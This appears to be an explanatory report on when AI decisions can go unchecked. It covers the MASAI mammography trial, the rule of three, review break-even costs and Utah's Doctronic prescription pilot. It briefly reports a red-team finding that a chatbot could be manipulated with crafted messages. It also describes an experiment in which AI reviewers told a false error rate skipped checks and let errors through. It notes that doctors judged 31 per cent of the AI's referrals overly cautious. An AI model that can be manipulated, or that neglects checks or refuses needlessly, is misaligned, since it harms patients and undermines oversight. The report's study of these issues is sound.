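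*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reported the final results. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

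| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening caught, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall. The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with AI support.

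### Why MASAI shows "no worse" but not "better"

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers were willing to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers, given how much work the AI might save. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer (a ratio of 0.88). But interval cancers are rare enough for chance to matter, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more (ratios of 0.65 to 1.18).

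That whole range is below 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority. But the range includes 1.00, meaning no difference, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12 per cent reduction as established. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately calls it nonsignificant.

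The choice of margin is a value judgement. An increase of 20 per cent would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Someone who thought that was too many might set the margin at 15 per cent. By that standard, MASAI did not show that AI support was safe enough, because the confidence interval reaches 1.18, an increase of 18 per cent.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but its benefit to patients is less certain. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining 65 or so may have been caught at the next round of screening, and finding those earlier could help. Others may never have caused harm, so the women would have been treated unnecessarily. The European panel thinks the extra detections are a benefit, since most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph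 nodes. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. This is encouraging, but harmless invasive cancers would also tend to be small, and two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish them from dangerous ones.

The trial did not measure deaths either. Kristina Lång, who led it, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality" (*A second set of eyes*).

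MASAI tested AI together with radiologists, so its results are little evidence of how AI would perform alone. At least one radiologist read every scan, and only radiologists could recall a woman or give her the all-clear. The AI decided by itself only whether a scan got a second reader. MASAI is strong evidence for delegating that step in a similar clinic, but not for delegating the diagnosis. It also cannot separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks.

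For the trial's results to apply elsewhere, the clinic would need to be quite similar. All the readings took place at one unit with 16 radiologists, and only those with more than two years' experience could read a scan alone. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain, in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), that the results might not carry over to other countries, AI systems, mammography machines or less experienced staff. The trial also collected no data on ethnicity.

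Software updates create a further gap between the trial and practice. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. For interval cancers the two were practically level, at 44.5 and 45.0 per cent. The update looks like an improvement, but a clinic that installs it will sort scans differently from the clinic in the trial. Lund University says many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

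### FRAME: observing how people use AI

The MASAI researchers could tell radiologists exactly how to use the software. An office that gives its staff a general-purpose chatbot has much less control over how they use it. One caseworker may ask it to summarise a file, while another asks whether to refuse a claim. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, call this variation "user entropy" and argue that most tests wrongly treat it as noise.

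Under one proposal, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, would recruit thousands of people to use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks. Participants would record how they phrased requests, where they got confused and when they gave up. FRAME would also run the same tasks as scripted chatbot sessions without human users, and comparing the two would show what changes when people are involved. For example, scripted sessions might show that a chatbot nearly always applies a benefit rule correctly. Sessions with human participants might show that caseworkers often forget to mention a claimant's irregular wages, so the chatbot applies the rule to incomplete information.

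FRAME would turn these observations into regular public indicators, such as how much AI output people have to redo and whether a system works equally well in different languages. Holmes and colleagues, whose work is part of the same project, add that an organisation should decide what matters in its own setting before it picks any measure. In their illustrative example, a rail company considering an AI hiring tool would first ask managers, recruiters and others affected what worries them, such as extra work, lost skills or blame shifting to junior staff. It would then define each concern precisely enough to observe, and work out which ones it can study only by watching people at work.

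FRAME is still a plan. Schwartz and Waters report no results and have not yet settled the formulas for their indicators. To protect participants and confidential data, the panels would work on stand-in tasks, so no real person's benefit or job would depend on the answer. Participants might be less careful than they would be at work, or more careful because they know researchers will read their reports. The method could reveal misuses of a tool that its developer never imagined, but a particular office could not use it to find out how many of its own refusals are wrong.

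### Why compliance records are poor measures of performance

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that records collected for monitoring or legal compliance often cannot support claims about how well an AI system performs. An organisation that already uses AI may therefore be wrong to treat its incident reports, complaint counts and logs of staff overrides as field evidence.

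Reports on self-driving cars show why data from real use can be hard to compare. California required companies that test such cars on public roads to report their mileage and their "disengagements", the times when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. The state's motor vehicle department did not design these reports for ranking companies by disengagements per mile. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads can report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a busy city centre, even if its cars are worse. The US government's crash reports list crashes without the number of miles driven, so a company with a large fleet can look dangerous merely because its cars drive more.

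Similar problems would affect the benefits office. Suppose complaints about AI refusals fall from 100 one year to 50 the next. The office may have made fewer mistakes. But complaints could also have halved without its decisions improving, if it refused half as many claims, sent the difficult claims to human staff, or removed the complaints address from its letters.

Lin and colleagues cite a study with better records, which compared crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. Knowing the mileage made it possible to calculate crash rates, not just count crashes. But the mileage came from Waymo, which was also involved in the analysis and had an interest in the result. This problem is common because the organisation that runs a system usually has the best data about it. Lin and colleagues want operators to disclose how they defined and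 collected the data and chose the comparison, and outsiders to repeat the analysis where possible. They do not want to exclude operators from evaluations, since that would often make a good evaluation impossible.

They also propose an "evaluation contract", which sets out the claim an evaluation is meant to test and the evidence that would support it. For the benefits office, the claim might be that the AI wrongly refuses fewer entitled people than clerks do. The contract would define a wrongful refusal and specify which benefit claims count, how the office will find the correct answers, and how it will measure the clerks' performance on comparable cases. Lin and colleagues have not tested the idea, and they base it on self-driving cars alone. Their advice to plan an evaluation before launch is still sound, because an organisation may never recover information it failed to collect. If the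 benefits office wants to know next year how many of its refusals were wrong, it needs to start reinvestigating a random sample now, while claimants still have their payslips.

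## How much evidence is enough to stop checking every case?

An office that has clerks check every AI decision will eventually want to stop, because checking is slow and uses up much of the money the AI was meant to save. Suppose the benefits office reinvestigates a random sample of its system's refusals and finds them all correct. Whether it can stop checking every case depends first on how many refusals it sampled.

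### The rule of three

A sample with no errors limits how high the error rate could plausibly be, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. Suppose 1 refusal in 100 is wrong. Each randomly chosen refusal then has a 0.99 chance of being correct, so the chance that 300 are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about one in 20. At higher error rates, the chance is even smaller. After finding no errors in 300 cases, the office can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. The 95 per cent means that this method sets the limit too low at most one time in 20.

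If the error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives almost exactly 3/n when n is large, a result known as the rule of three. By this rule, 300 cases without an error show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 show that it is below 0.1 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for samples of more than 30, at a time when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

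A small sample with no failures can be falsely reassuring. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that stops monitoring the hearts of low-risk patients and has no cardiac arrests among the first 100. The true risk could still be as high as 3 in 100.

The rule applies only if the sample contains no errors. If the office finds one error in 300 cases, the limit rises from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. To get back below 1 per cent, the office would need to check about 475 cases in total and find no more errors. Even with a limit of 1 per cent, an office that refuses 2,000 claims a year could be refusing up to 20 of them wrongly.

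### Small groups need their own evidence

Suppose 15 of the 300 people in the sample, or 5 per cent, have irregular wages. If none of their cases has an error, the highest plausible error rate for the group is the q that solves (1 − q)¹⁵ = 0.05, which is about 18 per cent. The system could be wrong for nearly one in five people with irregular wages even though the office can truthfully report an overall error rate below 1 per cent.

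To support the claim "below 1 per cent" for this group, the office needs 300 clean cases from the group itself. A random sample would need about 6,000 people to include that many, so sampling the group separately requires far fewer checks. Drug safety specialists also apply the rule of three to separate age and gender groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

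The same problem affects data from driverless taxis. Waymo reports that its cars had 100 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in Atlanta than human drivers would have had. But by June 2026 they had driven only 8.6 million miles there, and Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. Human drivers would have none about 15 per cent of the time by luck. The evidence from all of Waymo's cities together is much stronger, because its cars had about 3 such crashes where the benchmark implies 58.

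### Whether a clean case is really clean

The arithmetic holds only if the auditor notices every error. When a study reports that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If an auditor catches only half of all errors, finding none in 300 cases supports the claim that the error rate is below 2 per cent, not below 1 per cent.

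The result also depends on what the auditor counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI tools that write up doctors' notes, cites an experiment in which the share of notes flagged in the same set fell from 35.2 to 9.1 per cent when reasonable clinical inferences no longer counted as errors. An evaluation contract helps because it fixes the definition before anyone knows which one will make the system look good.

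Using a second AI system as the auditor costs little but is risky, because two models may make the same mistakes. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second model rechecked 40 judgements and agreed with all of them. The study does not treat this agreement as verification. According to the paper, even if all 40 judgements were correct, the error rate could still be about 7 per cent.

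### When a review costs more than it saves

How low the error rate must be depends on what a review costs and how much loss it prevents. Let c be the cost of reviewing one case, q the error rate, d the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and L the loss from each uncaught error. On average, a review prevents a loss of q × d × L. The office can stop reviewing every case when this is less than c, which means q is below c ÷ (d × L).

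Suppose a review costs $10, a reviewer catches half of all errors, and each uncaught error costs $5,000. Reviewing a case that contains an error then saves $2,500 on average, so review breaks even at an error rate of 0.4 per cent (10 ÷ 2,500). Reviewing 1,000 cases costs $10,000. If those cases contain 10 errors, reviewers will catch five and prevent $25,000 in losses. If they contain two, reviewers will catch one and prevent $5,000, which is less than the reviews cost. By the rule of three, the office needs to audit about 750 cases and find no errors to show that the rate is below 0.4 per cent.

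| Cost of a review | Chance of catching an error | Loss per uncaught error | Error rate must be below | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50% | $5,000 | 0.4% | about 750 |
| $10 | 50% | $50,000 | 0.04% | about 7,500 |
| $10 | 10% | $5,000 | 2% | about 150 |

The last row shows that poor reviews make it easier to justify stopping, because a review that catches few errors is worth little. An office could give its clerks two minutes per file, find that they miss nearly every error, and conclude that it can stop the reviews. The calculation would be correct for two-minute reviews, but the office should also calculate whether slower, better reviews would be worth their cost.

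Manufacturers have long used a similar rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells his example of a television maker that paid 30 cents to test each chip and $30 to repair a set with a faulty one. Testing every chip was worthwhile only if more than 1 in 100 was faulty. The company was testing them all, though only 15 in 100,000 were faulty. Even below the break-even rate, a factory must keep inspecting samples to check that quality has not slipped. Papadakis, who applied the rule to several manufacturing cases in 1985, found that some processes never became reliable enough for full inspection to end.

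An office can also stop reviewing only some kinds of case. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 statements that an automatic verifier had accepted. Of the statements that a second AI judge disputed, 27.3 per cent were wrong, compared with 2.2 per cent of randomly chosen ones, so reviewers with limited time should start with the disputed statements.

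Sorting cases this way still requires evidence about the ones that nobody will review. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a system that looks for audit risks in company filings and refers uncertain cases to people. In a test on 310 filings, it cleared 182 automatically, all correctly. The developers still issued no certificate for its use, because their evidence did not meet the standard they had set. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.6 per cent after 182 cases without an error.

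### What the break-even rule leaves out

The rule requires a dollar value for each error, but some harms have no agreed value. A wrongly refused benefit may lead to an eviction, which the claimant and the finance ministry would value very differently. An office that counts only its own costs will set L far too low. One way to make the disagreement visible is to calculate how low L must be to justify stopping. With 300 clean audits and the same $10 reviews, stopping is justified only if an uncaught error costs less than $2,000. People can then debate whether a wrongful refusal costs less than that.

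No realistic sample is large enough to show that a very rare disaster is rare enough. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but as a working taxi service. Much of the evidence about very rare harms can come only from use, which is why Kalra and Paddock called for regulations that adapt as evidence arrives.

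The rule of three also assumes that errors occur independently and at a steady rate. Suppose one system wrongly refuses 40 people every year, while another makes no mistakes for nine years and then wrongly refuses 400 people in the tenth because of a faulty update. Both average 40 a year, but the 400 would all appeal at once, and many could wait months for money they need for rent. Nine years of clean audits would have given no warning of this. Robodebt was an extreme case of one fault that affected many people at once. An office that stops reviewing every case also needs a way to notice a sudden rise in refusals and switch the system off.

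### "Counting the Bandages": reviewers who were told a false error rate

People who believe a system is very reliable have less reason to check its work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how much checking is worthwhile and what happens when the checker is wrong about the error rate.

Under Lijo's proposed certification rule, anyone who says that a system's work needs no review should have about 3/q† clean audits (audits that found no errors) of the same kind of task, where q† ("q-dagger") is the error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile. In Lijo's main example, a checker needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, while a missed error leads to ten lost hours. In that case q† is about 0.85 per cent, and certification requires 352 clean audits.

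The paper also reports an experiment in which the reviewers were copies of an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than people. Each checked a draft that contained nine financial figures from three companies. The instructions gave three minutes as the time needed to look up a figure and ten hours as the time lost if a wrong one got through. Checking all nine would take 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error.

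When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, they mostly followed this arithmetic. At a rate of 2 per cent, three-quarters checked nothing, and at 10 per cent or more they all checked everything. Lijo then told reviewers that 3 per cent of drafts contained an error when 30 per cent did. Of 40 reviewers, 29 checked nothing, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of drafts. None got through when reviewers were told the true rate. Based on the times given in the instructions, for each draft the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking and caused 135 minutes of later work on average.

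A warning did not help much. Lijo told another 40 reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. Of these, 26 described the 3 per cent figure as unverified but still checked nothing.

The experiment tested one model on one task, with planted errors and explicit costs, and Lijo acknowledges that it is not direct evidence about human clerks. But it applies to organisations that use one AI system to check another, and it shows why a supplier's claimed error rate should not determine how much anyone checks. Lijo's model also suggests that it is safer to trust a system too little than too much. Overestimating a system's reliability tenfold can cost nearly five times as much as underestimating it tenfold.

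### Which baseline, and who has to prove it

An office may need two baselines. It should compare the AI with the clerks when deciding whether to replace them, and the AI alone with the AI plus review when deciding whether to stop reviewing the AI's decisions. Suppose clerks would wrongly refuse 400 people, the AI alone would wrongly refuse 200, and reviewers would catch half of the AI's errors. The AI alone would wrongly refuse fewer people than the clerks, but dropping the review would still raise wrongful refusals from 100 to 200.

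Both sides of a comparison must also define an error the same way. Driverless-car companies have to report even minor bumps, while many human drivers never report theirs. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined 736 reported driverless crashes and judged only 22 per cent serious enough for a person to have reported to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). Comparing all 736 with police records would have made the cars look much worse than they were. With matched definitions, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

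Average human performance may also be too low a standard. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, so a self-driving car could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than a sober one. Similarly, an AI system that beats overworked clerks might do worse than clerks with enough time. If the office could realistically hire more staff, it should compare the AI with that option too.

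When evidence is scarce, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. After 40 clean audits, an office can say that it has no evidence that its error rate is above 5 per cent, but a claimant can correctly reply that the office has not shown it to be below 5 per cent. Kalra and Paddock put the burden on the new technology by assuming that driverless cars are no safer than human drivers until the data show otherwise.

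Requiring 750 clean audits also puts the burden of proof on the office, because even the highest plausible error rate must be below break-even. An office that wanted only to minimise its expected costs would use its best estimate of the rate instead. If it started by treating all error rates as equally likely, its estimate would fall to the break-even rate of 0.4 per cent after about 250 clean audits. Under another standard starting assumption, about 125 would be enough. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using cautious upper limits in cost calculations can backfire, and recommends using everything already known about the risk.

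That is good advice for someone who bears both the costs and the losses. But a benefits office keeps the savings from dropping reviews, while claimants suffer most of the harm if its estimate is too optimistic. The office also has the records and the money for an audit, which claimants lack. It is therefore reasonable to hold the office to the stricter standard.

### When old evidence expires

An audit covers only the cases it examined, so using it to justify today's decisions means assuming that little has changed. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past audits cannot guarantee today's error rate without some such assumption. Suppose every payment that one bank approves automatically today is honest, and every one that another bank approves is fraudulent. The two banks can still have identical records, because neither will learn about its payments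 until customers complain weeks later.

Deng's solution is to choose a maximum speed at which the error rate might rise, multiply it by the average age of the audits, and add the result to the limit the audits support. Suppose the benefits office has 300 clean audits that are six months old on average, and assumes the error rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month. The audits originally supported a limit of 1 per cent, but now support only 1.6 per cent. If the office needs the rate to be below 1.5 per cent, the audits are no longer enough and it should go back to reviewing those cases.

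No single expiry date would suit every system, because the share of decisions that could be automated in Deng's simulations depended heavily on how fast the fraud rate was assumed to rise. Deng simulated audits on past online payments, with a requirement that no more than 2 per cent of automatically approved payments be fraudulent. If the fraud rate was assumed not to change, the bank could automate 84.4 per cent of its decisions. If it might rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, the bank could automate only 5.4 per cent. On a set of synthetic bank-account applications with the same 2 per cent limit, 99.2 per cent of decisions could be automated even with the largest rise Deng allowed for, 0.2 percentage points a month.

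Random audits have to continue after full review ends because they supply fresh evidence, but they take staff time. When Deng audited 10 per cent of the online payments, people had to review 23.2 per cent of all payments, including those the system was not allowed to decide. Auditing only 5 per cent raised the total to 27.0 per cent, because weaker evidence left more decisions to people. Auditing 30 per cent raised it to 37.6 per cent.

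A model update can make earlier evidence out of date, because the old audits tested a different system. The office does not always have to start again, since it can run the new version on the cases it has already audited and see where the results differ. If the old version got all 300 right and the new version gives the same answers, it has passed the same test. If the new version changes 20 answers, those 20 are probably errors, and the office should find out why they changed before relying on it. This check works only if the old cases still resemble current ones and the developer did not use them to train the new version.

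A change in population has the same effect. An audit of office workers' claims is weak evidence about seasonal farm workers' claims, and an audit done before a recession may not apply to the people who lose their jobs in it. Waymo analyses each new city separately, and its June 2026 update reported that it had only recently driven enough in Atlanta for its injury results there to be statistically significant. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that have been mapped in advance, so their record is weak evidence about country lanes.

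*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that calculations that assume nothing has changed are useful, even though that assumption is usually wrong. If a claim lacks enough evidence even under that assumption, it certainly lacks enough in practice.

### The cost of waiting for more evidence

Waiting for more evidence can do harm if the existing process is worse. RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared policies that would allow driverless cars on the road when they were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than human drivers. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, allowing them when they were only slightly safer could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the long-term saving was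 more than half a million lives in many scenarios.

The benefits office faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If its clerks wrongly refuse 400 people a year and the AI would wrongly refuse 200, each month the office delays using the AI leads to about 17 more wrongful refusals. The clerks didn't have to pass 750 audits before they started work, and requiring that only of the AI seems unfair to the people the clerks wrongly refuse.

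This is a strong argument against waiting for a perfect system, but it only applies when the AI is already known to be better. The RAND calculation is for cars that are at least 10 per cent safer than human drivers. Australia's officials had no comparable evidence for Robodebt, and starting sooner would have harmed people sooner. The office needs enough evidence to show that the AI makes better decisions than its clerks, which may take far fewer cases than showing that the AI needs no review.

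The argument also allows the office to keep checking. The office can start using the AI while clerks review every refusal, which gives claimants most of the benefit at once. If the clerks also investigate a random sample of cases thoroughly during this period, the office will have the audits it needs to decide whether it can stop reviewing every refusal.

The objection is strongest when reviews cause the delay. If claimants wait six weeks without money for a clerk to approve a correct decision, the cost of a review should include what they lose by waiting. If that is $40 per claimant, a review costs $50 instead of $10, the break-even error rate rises from 0.4 to 2 per cent, and about 150 clean audits are enough. The office could also pay approved claims immediately and review only the refusals. Entitled claimants would then not have to wait for a clerk to confirm an approval, but the office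 would risk paying some people who are not entitled.

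## How has a decision been handed to AI in stages?

An organisation can have people check every AI decision at first, and use what they find to decide when to check fewer. The US state of Utah is trying this with repeat prescriptions. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask an AI system from Doctronic, a New York start-up, to renew a prescription. At first, a doctor must approve every renewal. If the results are good, doctors will check renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually will check only a sample.

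### What Utah allowed

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise renewals of this kind. A 2024 law set up a state office that can temporarily waive such rules so that companies can test AI. The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state's licensing division promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlawful practice, or to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue. The agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either the office or the company can end it at any time. (US federal agencies can likewise exempt small pilots of their own from some AI rules.)

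A patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, it passes the case to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor.

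The system can renew only the roughly 190 drugs on a list attached to the agreement, which range from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) wrote that the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the last exclusion is incomplete. In the same memo, the office proposed requiring current laboratory results before the system renews certain blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It also proposed dropping flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials later showed to the state's medical board, reports that one drug has come off the list.

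### The three phases

In phase one, a doctor reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before a renewal goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, renewals for the next 1,000 patients go straight to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards. In phase three, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Press accounts have misreported both early phases. Some reported that doctors would check 250 renewals for each class of drug, but the agreement says 250 patients in total. The list has nine classes, so 250 per class would have meant 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will sample 10 per cent of cases in phase two, but under the agreement sampling begins only in phase three.

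The agreement is much vaguer about what the system must achieve to move to the next phase. It lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a human review, but sets no thresholds for them. State officials have said the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one. Without a threshold, the company and its critics can disagree about whether the same results are good enough.

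### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two doctors thought the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases.

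The AI referred the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a doctor without recommending renewal. Doctors judged 69 per cent of these referrals appropriate and 31 per cent overly cautious.

For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals. The first doctor accepted about 655 and queried 65, and the second doctor cleared about 43 of those 65. Neither doctor would approve the remaining 22 or so on the information available. About 87 other patients had to see a doctor when they could have had their renewal at once.

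The 97 per cent figure makes the AI look better than it should because only the disputed cases got a second opinion, which could turn a disagreement into an agreement but couldn't do the opposite. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 accepted renewals, they would probably have queried some of those too. The 91 per cent figure is fairer, and it may be respectable, since reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other, according to the state's slides. This suggests that many of the queries reflect ordinary differences between doctors.

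But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the company benefits if the pilot moves on to phase two. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient on metformin, a diabetes drug, has developed kidney trouble since the last prescription and doesn't mention it. Pharmacy records show only which drugs a patient collected, so the AI recommends renewal, the doctor sees nothing wrong, and the case counts as an agreement. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It said evaluators should also check whether the tool misses clinically significant problems.

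The state has started an independent evaluation, which includes checking the data Doctronic reported. This should show whether the company's doctors were too generous. To find problems like the patient's kidney trouble, the evaluators would also need medical records or a conversation with the patient.

Officials considered requiring the company to obtain each patient's full medical record. They chose to encourage this instead, partly because about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and so may have no record to obtain. They also noted that in ordinary practice a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refills with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a doctor's authorisation. This is a reasonable argument against holding the AI to a higher standard than doctors and pharmacists. But they concede in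 the memo that records matter most in the care of long-term conditions, which the pilot covers, and nobody has measured how often Utah's existing process renews prescriptions that should have been stopped.

### What the red-team report adds

Reviews of ordinary requests show how a system treats people who answer honestly, while a red-team test deliberately tries to make it misbehave. The security firm Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot and found that users could manipulate it with carefully worded messages. Doctronic's chief executives told MedCity News (2026) that this weakness is common to large language models and that Mindgard had not tested the Utah version, which gets a patient's list of drugs from their medical records.

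The state accepted much of that defence. On its status page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls the weaknesses potential and says the safeguards substantially limit the risk of harm to typical users. That claim is plausible for controlled drugs, which the system is blocked from dispensing. It is less reassuring for a patient who wants to keep taking a permitted drug and has learned which answers lead to a refusal. That patient could get a renewal by lying, without hacking the system, and a doctor who read the same false answers would probably approve it too.

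### Why the medical board wanted to stop it

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that a refill is a medical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

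The state refused the board's request the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The state also kept the power to change or cancel the pilot if the system failed to meet safety benchmarks. The board only advises the department, so it could not make the state comply.

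Having a doctor in phase one was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it doesn't address the board's main objection, which is to the phases in which a renewal goes out before any doctor has seen it. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) similarly complained that human review in such pilots becomes episodic rather than continuous. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

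The dispute led to some changes. Officials found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. They proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals in the pilot, since a company that takes over a doctor's judgement should also take on the liability.

Phase two had not begun when Fierce Healthcare reported on the pilot about seven months after launch. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot's original 12 months ended in October 2026, so the later phases depend on the extension.

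### What 250 patients can show

Suppose phase one ends with 250 patients and no serious harm. By the rule of three, the risk of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no serious harm in 250 patients would be 78 per cent. At 100,000 renewals a year, that risk would mean about 100 people seriously harmed each year.

Even the 1.2 per cent limit applies only to the AI and a doctor working together, because a doctor could stop any bad renewal in phase one. Judging the AI alone requires knowing how often it recommends a renewal that doctors would not approve. If the five-month rates held for 250 patients with one request each, the AI would recommend about 180 renewals, and both doctors would query about five of them. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 6 per cent. Few of those renewals would do serious harm,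 since Doctronic's analysis of early disagreements put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". But the estimate is far too imprecise to show that doctors are no longer needed.

There is even less evidence on any one drug. If the 250 patients were spread evenly, there would be little more than one per drug. If ten of them take a blood thinner and all ten do well, the risk for people on blood thinners could still be as high as 26 per cent. Slow harms may not appear at all, because a patient whose kidneys decline over a year may never link the decline to a renewal and report it.

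Phase two would provide much better evidence. A thousand patients without serious harm would lower the upper limit on the rate of such harm to 0.3 per cent, and no doctor would have screened the renewals first. It would also put patients at risk from the AI's unscreened decisions for the first time, so the state needs a firm reason to begin it.

### Utah's newer pilots

Utah did set pass marks for another company, Legion Health, whose system renews some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the system's rate of agreement with doctors to exceed 98 per cent on the first 250 requests and 99 per cent on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91 and 97 per cent would both miss the first pass mark. The two systems handle different drugs and may count agreement differently, but it is hard to see why only one has pass marks.

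Nolla Health's pilot goes beyond renewals. Its system issues first prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| | Doctor reviews before issue | Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Doctor reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
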